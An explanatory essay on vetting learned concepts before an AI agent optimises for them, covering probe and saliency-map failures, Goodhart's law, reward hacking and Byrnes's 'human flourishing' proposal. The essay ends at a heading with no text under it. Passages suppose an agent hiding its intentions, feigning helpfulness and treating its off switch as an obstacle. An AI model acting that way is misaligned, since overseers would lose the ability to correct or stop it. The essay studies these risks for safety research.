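# Can People Vet a Learned Concept Before an AI Agent Optimises for It?

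## What it means to inspect a concept before an agent optimises for it

Machine-learning models learn to distinguish properties such as "dog" or "harmful request". These learned properties are called concepts, and researchers can usually read them from a model's internal activity. Developers can then make a concept part of an AI agent's objective, which is whatever they train or build the agent to pursue. Before they do, people can try to check that the concept matches its name. This is hard because a concept can match its name on every available example and still differ from the concept people mean by that name.

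In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a language model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One probe, on Google's Gemma-3-27b-it, scored 100% on held-out requests from the collections that had supplied its training data, but recognised only 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection. The researchers then had another model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three language models, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned the way harmful requests were phrased, along with some alarming words. Testing on held-out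 requests had not revealed this.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses an old fable about a neural network for spotting tanks to illustrate the general problem. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy ones, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The labelled photographs fitted several concepts (tanks, sunshine, brightness), so they did not show which one the trainers meant. A person could say which was meant, but only if asked the right question. If the system asked only about its borderline cases, it would present fields of random pixels at middling brightness, the person would answer "not a tank" each time, and the network would end up with a stricter threshold for sunshine.

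An inspection gate is a check by people that a learned concept must pass before it can influence an objective. (The phrase is a descriptive label, not a term of art.) Somebody has to have the power to turn the concept down, and the check has to come before the optimisation. Where the gate should stand depends on how the concept gets in:

- A developer can write the concept into a reward function as one term among others, for instance a bonus whenever a detector for "cup on the table" fires.
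- A probe's score can itself serve as the reward, as developers have done with a probe for factual claims.
- A reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences so that another model can train on its score, can pick up a concept that nobody named. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the hypothetical case of a reward model that learns length as a stand-in for quality. Selecting on its score then yields longer answers and no better ones.
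- Preference data, in which people or models mark one of two answers as the better, can carry any concept that happens to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones.
- The concept can sit inside the agent as a goal, so that the agent runs the expected outcomes of its own plans through a learned function and picks the plan that scores best.

When a concept is optimised through training, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) explains why an unintended concept affects the model as strongly as an intended one. Developers usually maximise a reward r while penalising the model for straying from its starting point π₀. In the ideal result, the probability of output y for input x is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward bundles several independent concepts, r is a sum of terms log cᵢ, where cᵢ is the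 output's score on concept i. Each concept then multiplies the output's probability by cᵢ raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1 and one output scores twice as high as another on a single concept, that concept multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. The same formula applies to concepts that the developers wanted and to those that came along with the data.

### What the inspector looks at

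A saliency map marks the parts of a single input that mattered most to the model's output, according to the method used to calculate it. The simplest methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map shows where in the input the model was sensitive, but the inspector has to guess what it was responding to there. For example, highlights on a dog's head fit "dog", "ears" and "fur" about equally well.

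Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit inside the network, such as a neuron. The inspector can also study top examples, which are the real inputs from a dataset that activate the unit most, and look for what they share.

A clear theme among the inputs that most activate a unit is weak evidence that the unit stands for anything in particular, because people find such themes easily. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, and on novels they had characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80%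 of the neurons they examined and 82% of random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), compared with 14% of sets of ten sentences drawn at random. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to looking only at highly activating inputs, which leaves out how the unit behaves on all the others.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature tracks one thing. A person or a language model may then write a short description of a feature, usually based on the examples that activate it most strongly, so any problems with those examples carry over into the description.

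With a probe, the inspector names the concept first and supplies examples with and without it. A linear probe learns a direction v and an offset b, and counts the concept as present when z·v + b is above zero, where z is the model's internal activity. Probes are usually checked by their accuracy on fresh examples, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that this accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object on a standard image network, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then trained a second probe whose positive examples were all pictures without the object that an ordinary probe had wrongly flagged. The second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions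 of the two probes had a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

Better test data can expose some of these shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe for the colour of "node A" in a diagram reached 100% accuracy in some regions by reading off the local colour, without detecting whether the node was A. The researchers responded by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable".

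TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) takes the direction v from such a probe and measures how sensitive the model's output is to it. It can reveal that a diagnosis depends on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, but only if someone thought to test for tags. A concept bottleneck builds inspection into the model by passing every decision through a layer of named concepts that a person can read. However, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point to earlier work on information leakage, in which the concept layer carries information about the answer that its names do not cover.

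The explanations these methods produce can be good in two unrelated senses. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a 2018 experiment in which Julius Adebayo and others found that a then-popular class of saliency methods was insensitive to whether the network had been trained. A map from such a method can highlight the dog in a photo and still carry no information about what the network learned. The opposite case matters just as much for vetting. A faithful explanation of a faulty concept should look wrong, and an inspector who assumes the explanation is at fault will miss the problem with the concept. The risk is greatest where the inspector chose the concept's name. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers rarely question the directions they set out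 to find, though they scrutinise those that an algorithm discovered.

### Scoring the gate as a screening test

Whatever the inspector looks at, the gate either accepts or rejects the concept, so the arithmetic of medical screening applies. The hit rate is the share of faulty concepts that the gate rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound concepts that it rejects. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 concepts are faulty, and the gate has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

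| Invented example | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Rejected | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The gate reduces the share of faulty concepts from 5% before inspection to about 1.2% among those approved, though ten faulty concepts still get through. It also rejects 95 sound concepts and only 40 faulty ones, which will tempt a busy team to start overruling its inspectors. Accuracy is a poor measure of the gate's usefulness, because the gate decides correctly in 895 cases out of 1,000, while approving every concept would be correct in 950.

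The result also depends on how common faults are. If 500 of the 1,000 concepts were faulty, the same inspectors would approve 100 faulty concepts among 550, or 18%. If each concept in the first example also needed approval from a second inspector with the same error rates, the number of faulty concepts approved would fall from ten to two, and the number of sound concepts rejected would rise to about 180. These figures hold only if the two inspectors err independently, which is doubtful when both are looking at the same misleading picture.

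Researchers plant faults in models because they can measure the share of faults that inspectors catch only if they already know the faults are there. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found in a blinded study of planted shortcuts that inspectors' success depends on whether they know what to look for. Measuring false alarms requires a separate test, using models known to be free of the fault.

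At many gates, the inspector simply checks a batch of examples and approves the concept if there are no mistakes. A rule from medical statistics gives the highest error rate that is compatible with such a result at 95% confidence. If a concept is wrong on a proportion p of cases, the chance that n independent examples all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small clinical trials, states as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is above about 30, this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who reported operations without complications to use this "rule of three". Three hundred flawless examples are compatible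 with an error rate of 1%, and 3,000 with 0.1%. Ten flawless examples, a common number in displays of top examples, would be compatible with an error rate of 26%.

Even this bound applies only to the distribution the examples came from. Top examples are not a random sample, so the rule gives no bound for them. Wang and colleagues' perfect score was evidence of a low error rate on requests like those in the probe's training data, but not on HarmBench, where the same probe missed more than four in five requests.

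### Why optimisation changes the stakes

An error rate of 1% may be tolerable in a concept used only to sort photographs, but an agent that optimises for a concept compares many options and acts on the one that scores best. If the concept is wrong about 1% of options, 1,000 random options will include ten errors on average, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. An error does no harm if the agent passes over the affected option, as it does when a good option looks bad. But because the agent picks the highest score, it selects bad options that errors make look excellent.

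This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. In the regressional form, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a team chosen purely for height will be less skilled than people would expect from the general trend, because the selection favours players whose height overstates their ability. In the extremal form, strong optimisation reaches options unlike any on which people had seen the measure work, and the measure can fail there without warning.

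*Embedded Agency* includes a calculation that applies directly to vetting a concept before an agent optimises for it. Suppose inspectors have established that a concept overrates options by at most c on average, across a distribution they trust. An agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of that distribution may overrate its choice by as much as c/f on average. This is because choosing by score can favour overrated options, and in the worst case all of the overrating sits in that top fraction. With f at 1%, the average error can be a hundred times what the inspectors measured.

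Do errors in fact gather at the top? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked at about the simplest search there is: generate n answers to a mathematics or programming problem, score them with a reward model, and keep the best. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination can produce a reversal. Assume that scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If μ_c is the larger mean and σ_w the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

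n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

In an invented example, correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the spread of scores is 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. The crossover then comes at about 260 answers. Well beyond that point, further search pushes the chance of choosing a correct answer towards zero. If the correct answers have the wider spread instead, accuracy eventually climbs towards 100%.

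Optimisation may or may not ruin an imperfect concept. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for a family of such methods, true quality keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction once as the search gets stronger. Which of these happens depends heavily on rare, extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, raising the measure keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between them fades away among the highest values. They also construct a case where the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare. In that case, raising the measure drives the goal down to its minimum. *On Goodhart's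 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) earlier showed that when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal move in opposite directions among the top values.

This is awkward for a gate that relies on ordinary examples, because a few hundred of them contain very little information about tails. To see the tail, inspectors can run their own search and examine the options that the concept rates highest. But these options were selected for looking good, and *Embedded Agency* argues that nobody could trust a person's judgement of proposals that an optimiser had tuned to that judgement. Inspecting the concept beforehand avoids that problem, but the inspectors may never see the kind of option that the agent will end up choosing.

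## A proposal: find "human flourishing" in an agent's model of the world and give it value

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who studies the human brain for what it may reveal about the safety of future AI, proposed building an agent's motivation around one learned concept. The agent would first learn a model of the world. People would then find the activity in that model that stands for "human flourishing" and edit the agent to value it very highly. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre, though he knew of none better for the kind of system he had in mind, and he could not say whether it would lead to a good future. The plan depends on people inspecting the concept before the agent optimises for it, because the concept they approved would steer everything a very capable agent did.

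### How the edit would work

The plan is for "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, which Byrnes expects to use model-based reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns to predict the world, uses its predictions to compare possible plans, and learns from rewards which kinds of plan are worth carrying out. In Byrnes's account of the human brain, the cortex produces thoughts and the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, assign each thought a positive or negative value. As a simplification, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

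V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the value of concept i and wᵢ reflects how prominent that concept is in the thought. The thought of a moon poster thus takes some of its value from "the moon", some from "poster on a wall" and some from "white circle on a black background". Byrnes imagines somebody whose idol declares that the moon is wonderful. That person's value for "the moon" shoots up, and with it the appeal of moon-themed trading cards and of training as an astronaut, though nobody has recommended either.

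The edit would do the same for "human flourishing", perhaps with every other value set to zero. An agent with limited foresight would still need to value useful habits such as recharging its battery. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade gradually, while a learning rule passes some of the value of flourishing to whatever helps to bring it about. The agent would then value many concepts when people had vetted only one, and nothing in its code would separate ends from means. Byrnes hopes that the inherited values would stay smaller than the original one, but admits that the agent might instead pursue the means at the expense of flourishing.

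The inspectors also have limited time, because they cannot start until the agent has learned the concept and must finish before it is able and willing to undermine them. Isolating the agent, or having it learn only by watching at first, might give them longer.

### Flourishing, or people talking about it

The crudest way to find the concept is to play YouTube videos to the agent and record which of its neurons are active when somebody says "human flourishing". Byrnes points out that those neurons may instead stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing", or even for a person saying them in a YouTube video. He says people should therefore treat the neurons as a candidate and, before making the edit, study when else they are active and what they connect to.

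The inspectors have a good test here because the rival concepts would apply to different scenes. They can show the agent a contented village where nobody says the phrase, and then a dull lecture that keeps repeating it. They would also need to confirm that the agent can tell the real world from the videos. Byrnes considers this particularly important and thinks it may require some training in a robot body.

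Other goals are much harder to test. Byrnes considered "I am being helpful and open to correction", but to find that concept people would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful, and an agent with hidden motives might behave the same way. Videos don't solve this, because a clip of Alice deceiving Bob teaches an agent about deception between other people. An agent that dislikes deception in general, rather than its own acts of deceiving, might try to control people so that they stop lying. Byrnes chose "human flourishing" partly because it corresponds to situations that a model can learn to recognise from examples, so the need to locate and check the concept already restricts which goals the plan can use.

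Approving the wrong concept could be hard to undo. Byrnes argues that the agent would not trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon would not settle for a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A reader replied that the same mechanism protects mistaken values, since someone who already mistakes the paper circle for the moon will judge any proposed correction by how it affects the paper circle.

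Developers also can't count on fixing the mistake later. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, which announces the January 2026 revision of his online series, Byrnes describes how developers fix such agents now. They train one, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. This works until an agent plans well enough to treat the switch as an obstacle. It may then hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

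The revision also warns against pinning too much hope on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Byrnes gives four reasons:

- People may never understand some entries in the agent's model of the world, such as the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses.
- If one entry takes careful study, millions of them are out of reach.
- The agent keeps learning as it runs, so people would have to keep pausing it to analyse it afresh.
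- A less careful competitor would let its own agent run at full speed.

Byrnes still supports interpretability as one component of a plan. He has also suggested an aid that would take few resources, a set of about 30,000 small detectors, one for each word in the dictionary, that would show what the agent was currently thinking about without influencing its choices. The second reason is weaker here than against reading a whole mind, since the inspectors need to understand only one entry and its connections. The third and fourth reasons apply in full, because they concern what happens after the concept has passed inspection.

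### Several concepts that fit the same examples

Byrnes's objection is an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, calls an ambiguous induction. Arbital's entry on the problem illustrates it with the tank fable. An inspector has to think of the other concepts that would fit the examples, and the entry sketches some ways software could help. The system could generate random instances of its learned concept and look for differences between them and the real positive examples. For the tank network, many of these instances would be bright pictures with no tank. Developers could also block the learned concept, retrain the system, and see whether it finds a second concept that fits the same labels.

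Finding a rival concept in this way gives people two definite concepts to choose between. Asking them to label odd cases is less useful if they can't see what the question is about, as with the tank network's pixel fields. Inspectors can easily be shown cases where flourishing and talk of flourishing differ. They would have more trouble choosing between two ideas of a good life that agree about every life anyone leads today, because they would have to judge imaginary societies and might have no settled opinion about them.

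One commenter on the entry argues that making a system want to ask about an ambiguity is harder than making it able to notice one, since a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say on seeing the two classifications side by side. Another commenter points out a circularity. If the system is still learning what a "user" is and what it means for one to "want" something, its designers cannot assume that it already cares about the user's wishes. The first commenter accepts this and suggests that easier, early inferences could guide the harder ones if designers think carefully about how far to trust them.

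The argument limits what an approval means, but it does not make the gate useless. Inspectors can rule out only the rivals that they think of or their tools find, and an agent with options beyond those in the training examples may act on a rival that nobody listed.

### Drawing the boundary tightly

A concept that admits fewer unfamiliar cases would make that list less critical. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is tighter, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is tighter still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the tightest, but it isn't simple and leaves no room for a new case. A conservative concept is simple while admitting as little as possible.

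Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If no example was poisonous, the simplest rule that separates burritos from the rest need not exclude poison. People could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the rule might still allow ricin or, if they added an example of that too, radioactive iodine. A conservative rule stays close to the five good burritos, which contained no poison, so people would not have to foresee each poison. The rule has to classify the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one.

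Is this any more than an ordinary classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives? One commenter proposed training on roughly

loss = 100(1 − λ) · FP + (1 − λ) · FN + λ · R,

where FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, R is a penalty for complexity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Wrongly accepting something then costs a hundred times as much as wrongly rejecting it. This weighting suits a gate in front of an optimiser, but if the training data include no poisoned burritos, a rule that would accept them has a measured false-positive rate of zero, and a hundred times zero is still zero. The page's answer to a similar suggestion is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so the system has to stay very close to the positive examples. The commenter who gave the formula allowed that anything distinctive about conservative concepts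 would probably lie in detecting ambiguity, and pointed to "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system must either answer correctly or say that it does not know.

With conservatism, the inspector chooses sound examples and rules on exceptions instead of trying to imagine every way a burrito could kill someone. If the best plan includes an unusual step, such as assembling the burrito with nanomachines, the system can flag that step and wait for a person to approve it. People make these checks repeatedly, on the system's plans. Arbital cautions that strong optimisation might still find a dangerous case inside a narrow boundary, and that flagging has all the usual problems of relying on a user's judgement.

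The method also suits making burritos better than promoting flourishing. Yudkowsky proposes it for an AI that carries out limited tasks, where wrongly rejecting a good burrito does very little harm. Byrnes's agent would pursue its concept indefinitely. If the concept covered only lives like those in its examples, the agent might try to stop human society from changing, because every change would make people's lives match the concept less closely. Byrnes lists this among the ways his plan could fail.

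### When the agent's model of the world changes

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when a concept that worked in one model of the world stops making sense in a better one. "Concept extrapolation" is the task of carrying the concept into the new model in a way that people would endorse. For Byrnes's agent, "human flourishing" is a loose set of associations that tend to occur together in the present world. As the agent learns more, or considers plans that would transform the world, they may stop occurring together. Byrnes asks what the phrase would mean in a world of superintelligent octopuses and people merged with computers. The agent might also find that an endless game of *The Sims*, which simulates domestic life, matched its concept better than anything it could arrange for real people.

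So one approval is not enough, however carefully people make it. They also need to know when to check again, and Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could alert them. It might flag high uncertainty in the agent's detectors, disagreement between detectors that normally agree, or a plan that switches between seeming good and bad as the agent attends to different parts of it.

Deciding what to do once the alarm sounds is harder, and Byrnes has no answer that satisfies him. The agent could treat every doubtful plan as bad, which is safe as long as it can still get something done. If it never can, its programmers will keep reducing its caution until it becomes useful, and nobody knows whether enough caution will remain. Alternatively, the monitor could halt the agent and print out its internal activity, so that people could work out what it was considering and assign a value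 by hand. This is the inspection gate again, but harder, because the thought may be far stranger than "human flourishing" and the tools for reading it may not exist.

A third possibility is an agent that wants to consult people and gets better at it with practice. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that such an agent would tend to correct itself, because wanting to be helpful would include wanting to repair its own preferences in the way people wanted. Byrnes doubts this because "ask when unsure" is itself a learned concept that can splinter. For example, the agent may have to decide whether a drunk supervisor's answer counts, or whether it may ask a leading question. If its idea of what people want has drifted, it may no longer notice that anything needs repair.

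Errors also accumulate over repeated checks. Suppose, as an invented example, that each major change in the agent's model has a 5% chance of corrupting the concept, and that inspectors catch 80% of corruptions. Each change then has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that they miss. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one missed fault is about 10% after ten changes and 63% after a hundred. A later check may catch a fault that an earlier one missed, but only if the agent still allows people to correct it. Splintering therefore makes a single check inadequate, though repeated checks could still work in principle, as long as people can say what the concept ought to mean in the new circumstances. Byrnes sees no obvious fact about what flourishing "really" is that could settle such cases.

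### Concepts that people do not have

In 2015 Kaj Sotala, a researcher and writer on AI risk, raised the problem that a sufficiently capable AI might form "alien concepts", which are more sophisticated than any a human could have. The inspectors may have nothing to compare such a concept with, whereas a splintered concept begins as something familiar. They can still approve "human flourishing" on the day of the edit, but the agent may later start to describe the world, and people's place in it, in terms they cannot follow.

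John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, is more hopeful. He thinks some concepts are natural, meaning that the same information shows up in many separate places in the world. Daytime is an example, because if it is bright outside a house, it is very likely bright outside the office too. He expects minds that study the same world to converge on such concepts. Some of the AI's concepts will be new to people, but he thinks people can grasp them from examples, as someone raised in a desert can grasp snow on seeing some. Chess grandmasters have learned some concepts first found inside a machine, which is a little evidence for this, though from a narrow field.

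But understanding a new thing does not settle what it is worth. In an exchange with Wentworth, Byrnes imagined learning about emulated minds (people running as software) and having to decide whether their welfare mattered. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and above all consult his own reactions. Wentworth thought an AI could model this process well enough to predict the verdict without having human drives itself. Byrnes suspected that building such a model would amount to building a second, human-like AI inside the first.

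Wentworth's own 2022 proposal, "retarget the search", is close to Byrnes's plan. It assumes that advanced AI systems will contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it, and that their concepts will largely match human ones. People would use interpretability tools to find the concept they want and where the search holds its goal, then write the concept there. Wentworth has suggested a less ambitious target than human flourishing. If openness to correction turns out to be a natural concept, people could aim at that and would not need exact definitions of everything else they care about.

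Inspectors would then have to check both that the concept is the right one and that the place they have found controls what the system pursues. If several processes share control, or if the supposed goal is only a record of one, a sound concept could pass inspection and have little effect on the system's behaviour. The proposal is as vulnerable to splintering as Byrnes's plan, though an explicit target may make later corrections easier.

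Wentworth also describes a failure that could happen even with a perfect reading of the concept. Someone asks for a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage, and gets a working design. Their values are not in doubt, and "fusion generator" means what it should, but they never asked whether the design would also help people make bombs. Byrnes thinks that training inventors to look for unintended consequences and appointing critics to attack their plans would reduce such oversights, but that no human or AI could rule them out.

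## Saliency maps and the feeling of understanding

Byrnes's plan and Wentworth's both need people to look inside a network and recognise the concept they want. Saliency maps are among the most popular tools for looking inside image networks. Researchers have tested whether the maps depend on what the network learned and whether seeing them helps people judge the network better. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers.

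### How to compute a saliency map

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes a score S for a class such as "dog". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

The map has one value for each pixel. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the values. For example, if a network with two pixels computes the class score S = 3x₁ − x₂, the map is (3, −1) for every image. The first pixel has three times the influence of the second, and increasing the second lowers the class's score. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes. A pixel can matter to the score and still have a gradient near zero because the score has levelled off.

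Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this N times and takes the average:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ),

where each gᵢ is a fresh sample of noise from a bell curve. Speckles that differ from copy to copy average out.

Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Many units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. Normally, the gradient R that arrives at a ReLU from the layer above continues downwards if the unit was active and stops if it was not. Guided Backpropagation also stops every negative gradient:

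R_below = 1[f > 0] · 1[R_above > 0] · R_above,

where f is the unit's output and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The resulting pictures are much crisper, often with a clean outline of the object. But they no longer show the gradient of the score, so a crisp line need not mark anything to which the network is sensitive.

GradCAM, which several of the user studies below tested, works on a coarser scale. It uses the last layer that still has a spatial layout. This layer consists of many grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern occurs in each part of the image. GradCAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The result is usually a soft blob over part of the image.

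### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give evidence from two tests that some saliency methods are insensitive to training. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map for the same image after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. Such a network scores above 95% on its training images but no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

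Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially, and SmoothGrad maps changed too. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed. Across all the networks and datasets in the first test, their maps hardly changed even after the researchers had scrambled every layer. Two other methods, which in effect multiply the gradient by the image, gave mixed results. Their numbers changed a good deal, with positive and negative values jumbled, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could accept maps like these from a network trained on random labels.

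Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a saliency map that stays the same when those weights are replaced with random numbers cannot show which concept the network learned. People who used such maps to vet concepts would reject sound and faulty ones at the same rate, so the share of faulty concepts among those they approved would be as large as it was before vetting.

The unchanging maps mostly show the edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing routine that marks sharp transitions without a trained model, and found the two strikingly similar. They also worked out why this can happen in a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to that pixel at the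 positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform patch of sky, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, a different set is active and the gradient changes, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random. In a photo of a bird, these include the edges of the bird, which people expect a bird classifier to use.

### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains one digit and nothing else. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and an accurate method would then give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map was known and a random network should produce a different one. In one, they joined two photographs, such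 as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The method also passed their tests on altered digits.

They argue that even a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it does not separate good methods from bad, though they do not dispute that a useful map has to depend on the network.

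Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to both the scoring and the scrambling. A common measure of similarity between two maps depends on how closely their values vary together, so maps made of unrelated noise get an almost perfect score for having "changed". Plain gradients may do so well partly because they resemble noise. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation.

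Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and checked which maps best predicted the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, which counts against discarding it for failing the sanity checks. Binder and colleagues' argument about the lower layers is less persuasive for the tests in which Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the whole network and the maps still hardly changed.

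Later work has mostly tried to repair the tests. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a map is useful for vetting. It shows that the map depends on the network's weights in some way, but an inspector could still misread the map.

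### Stories about game-playing agents

People can misread a saliency map more easily when the network controls an agent, because they then use the map to explain a whole course of action. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a popular story, trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball into it. A saliency map from such an agent can highlight the tunnel, and a reviewer would naturally approve "aims at tunnels" as a description of what the agent has learned.

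Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of the papers. Researchers had backed only three of the claims with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

To make such readings testable, Atrey and colleagues put them in a fixed form: because a certain object is salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then changed the state of the game, rather than individual pixels, and checked whether the saliency changed as the reading implied. They tried this on three readings of their own, in Breakout and in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man:

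- **The tunnel in Breakout.** If the agent looks for tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the wall of bricks moves sideways. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.
- **The score in Amidar.** The score display was often as salient as the player's own character, as if the agent used the score to find its way around the board. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's play suffered to differing degrees, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course each time. The display did affect the agent, but the map gave almost no indication of how much.
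- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent was watching for them. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relation between saliency and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

None of the three readings held up. Three readings from two games cannot show how many of the 46 published claims would fail, and Atrey and colleagues did not test those claims. The reading about the enemies is still a useful warning, because the researchers thought they saw a pattern on screen that a simple count did not support. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them. At an inspection gate, approval would then depend on the experiment.

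### Can people predict or choose models better with maps?

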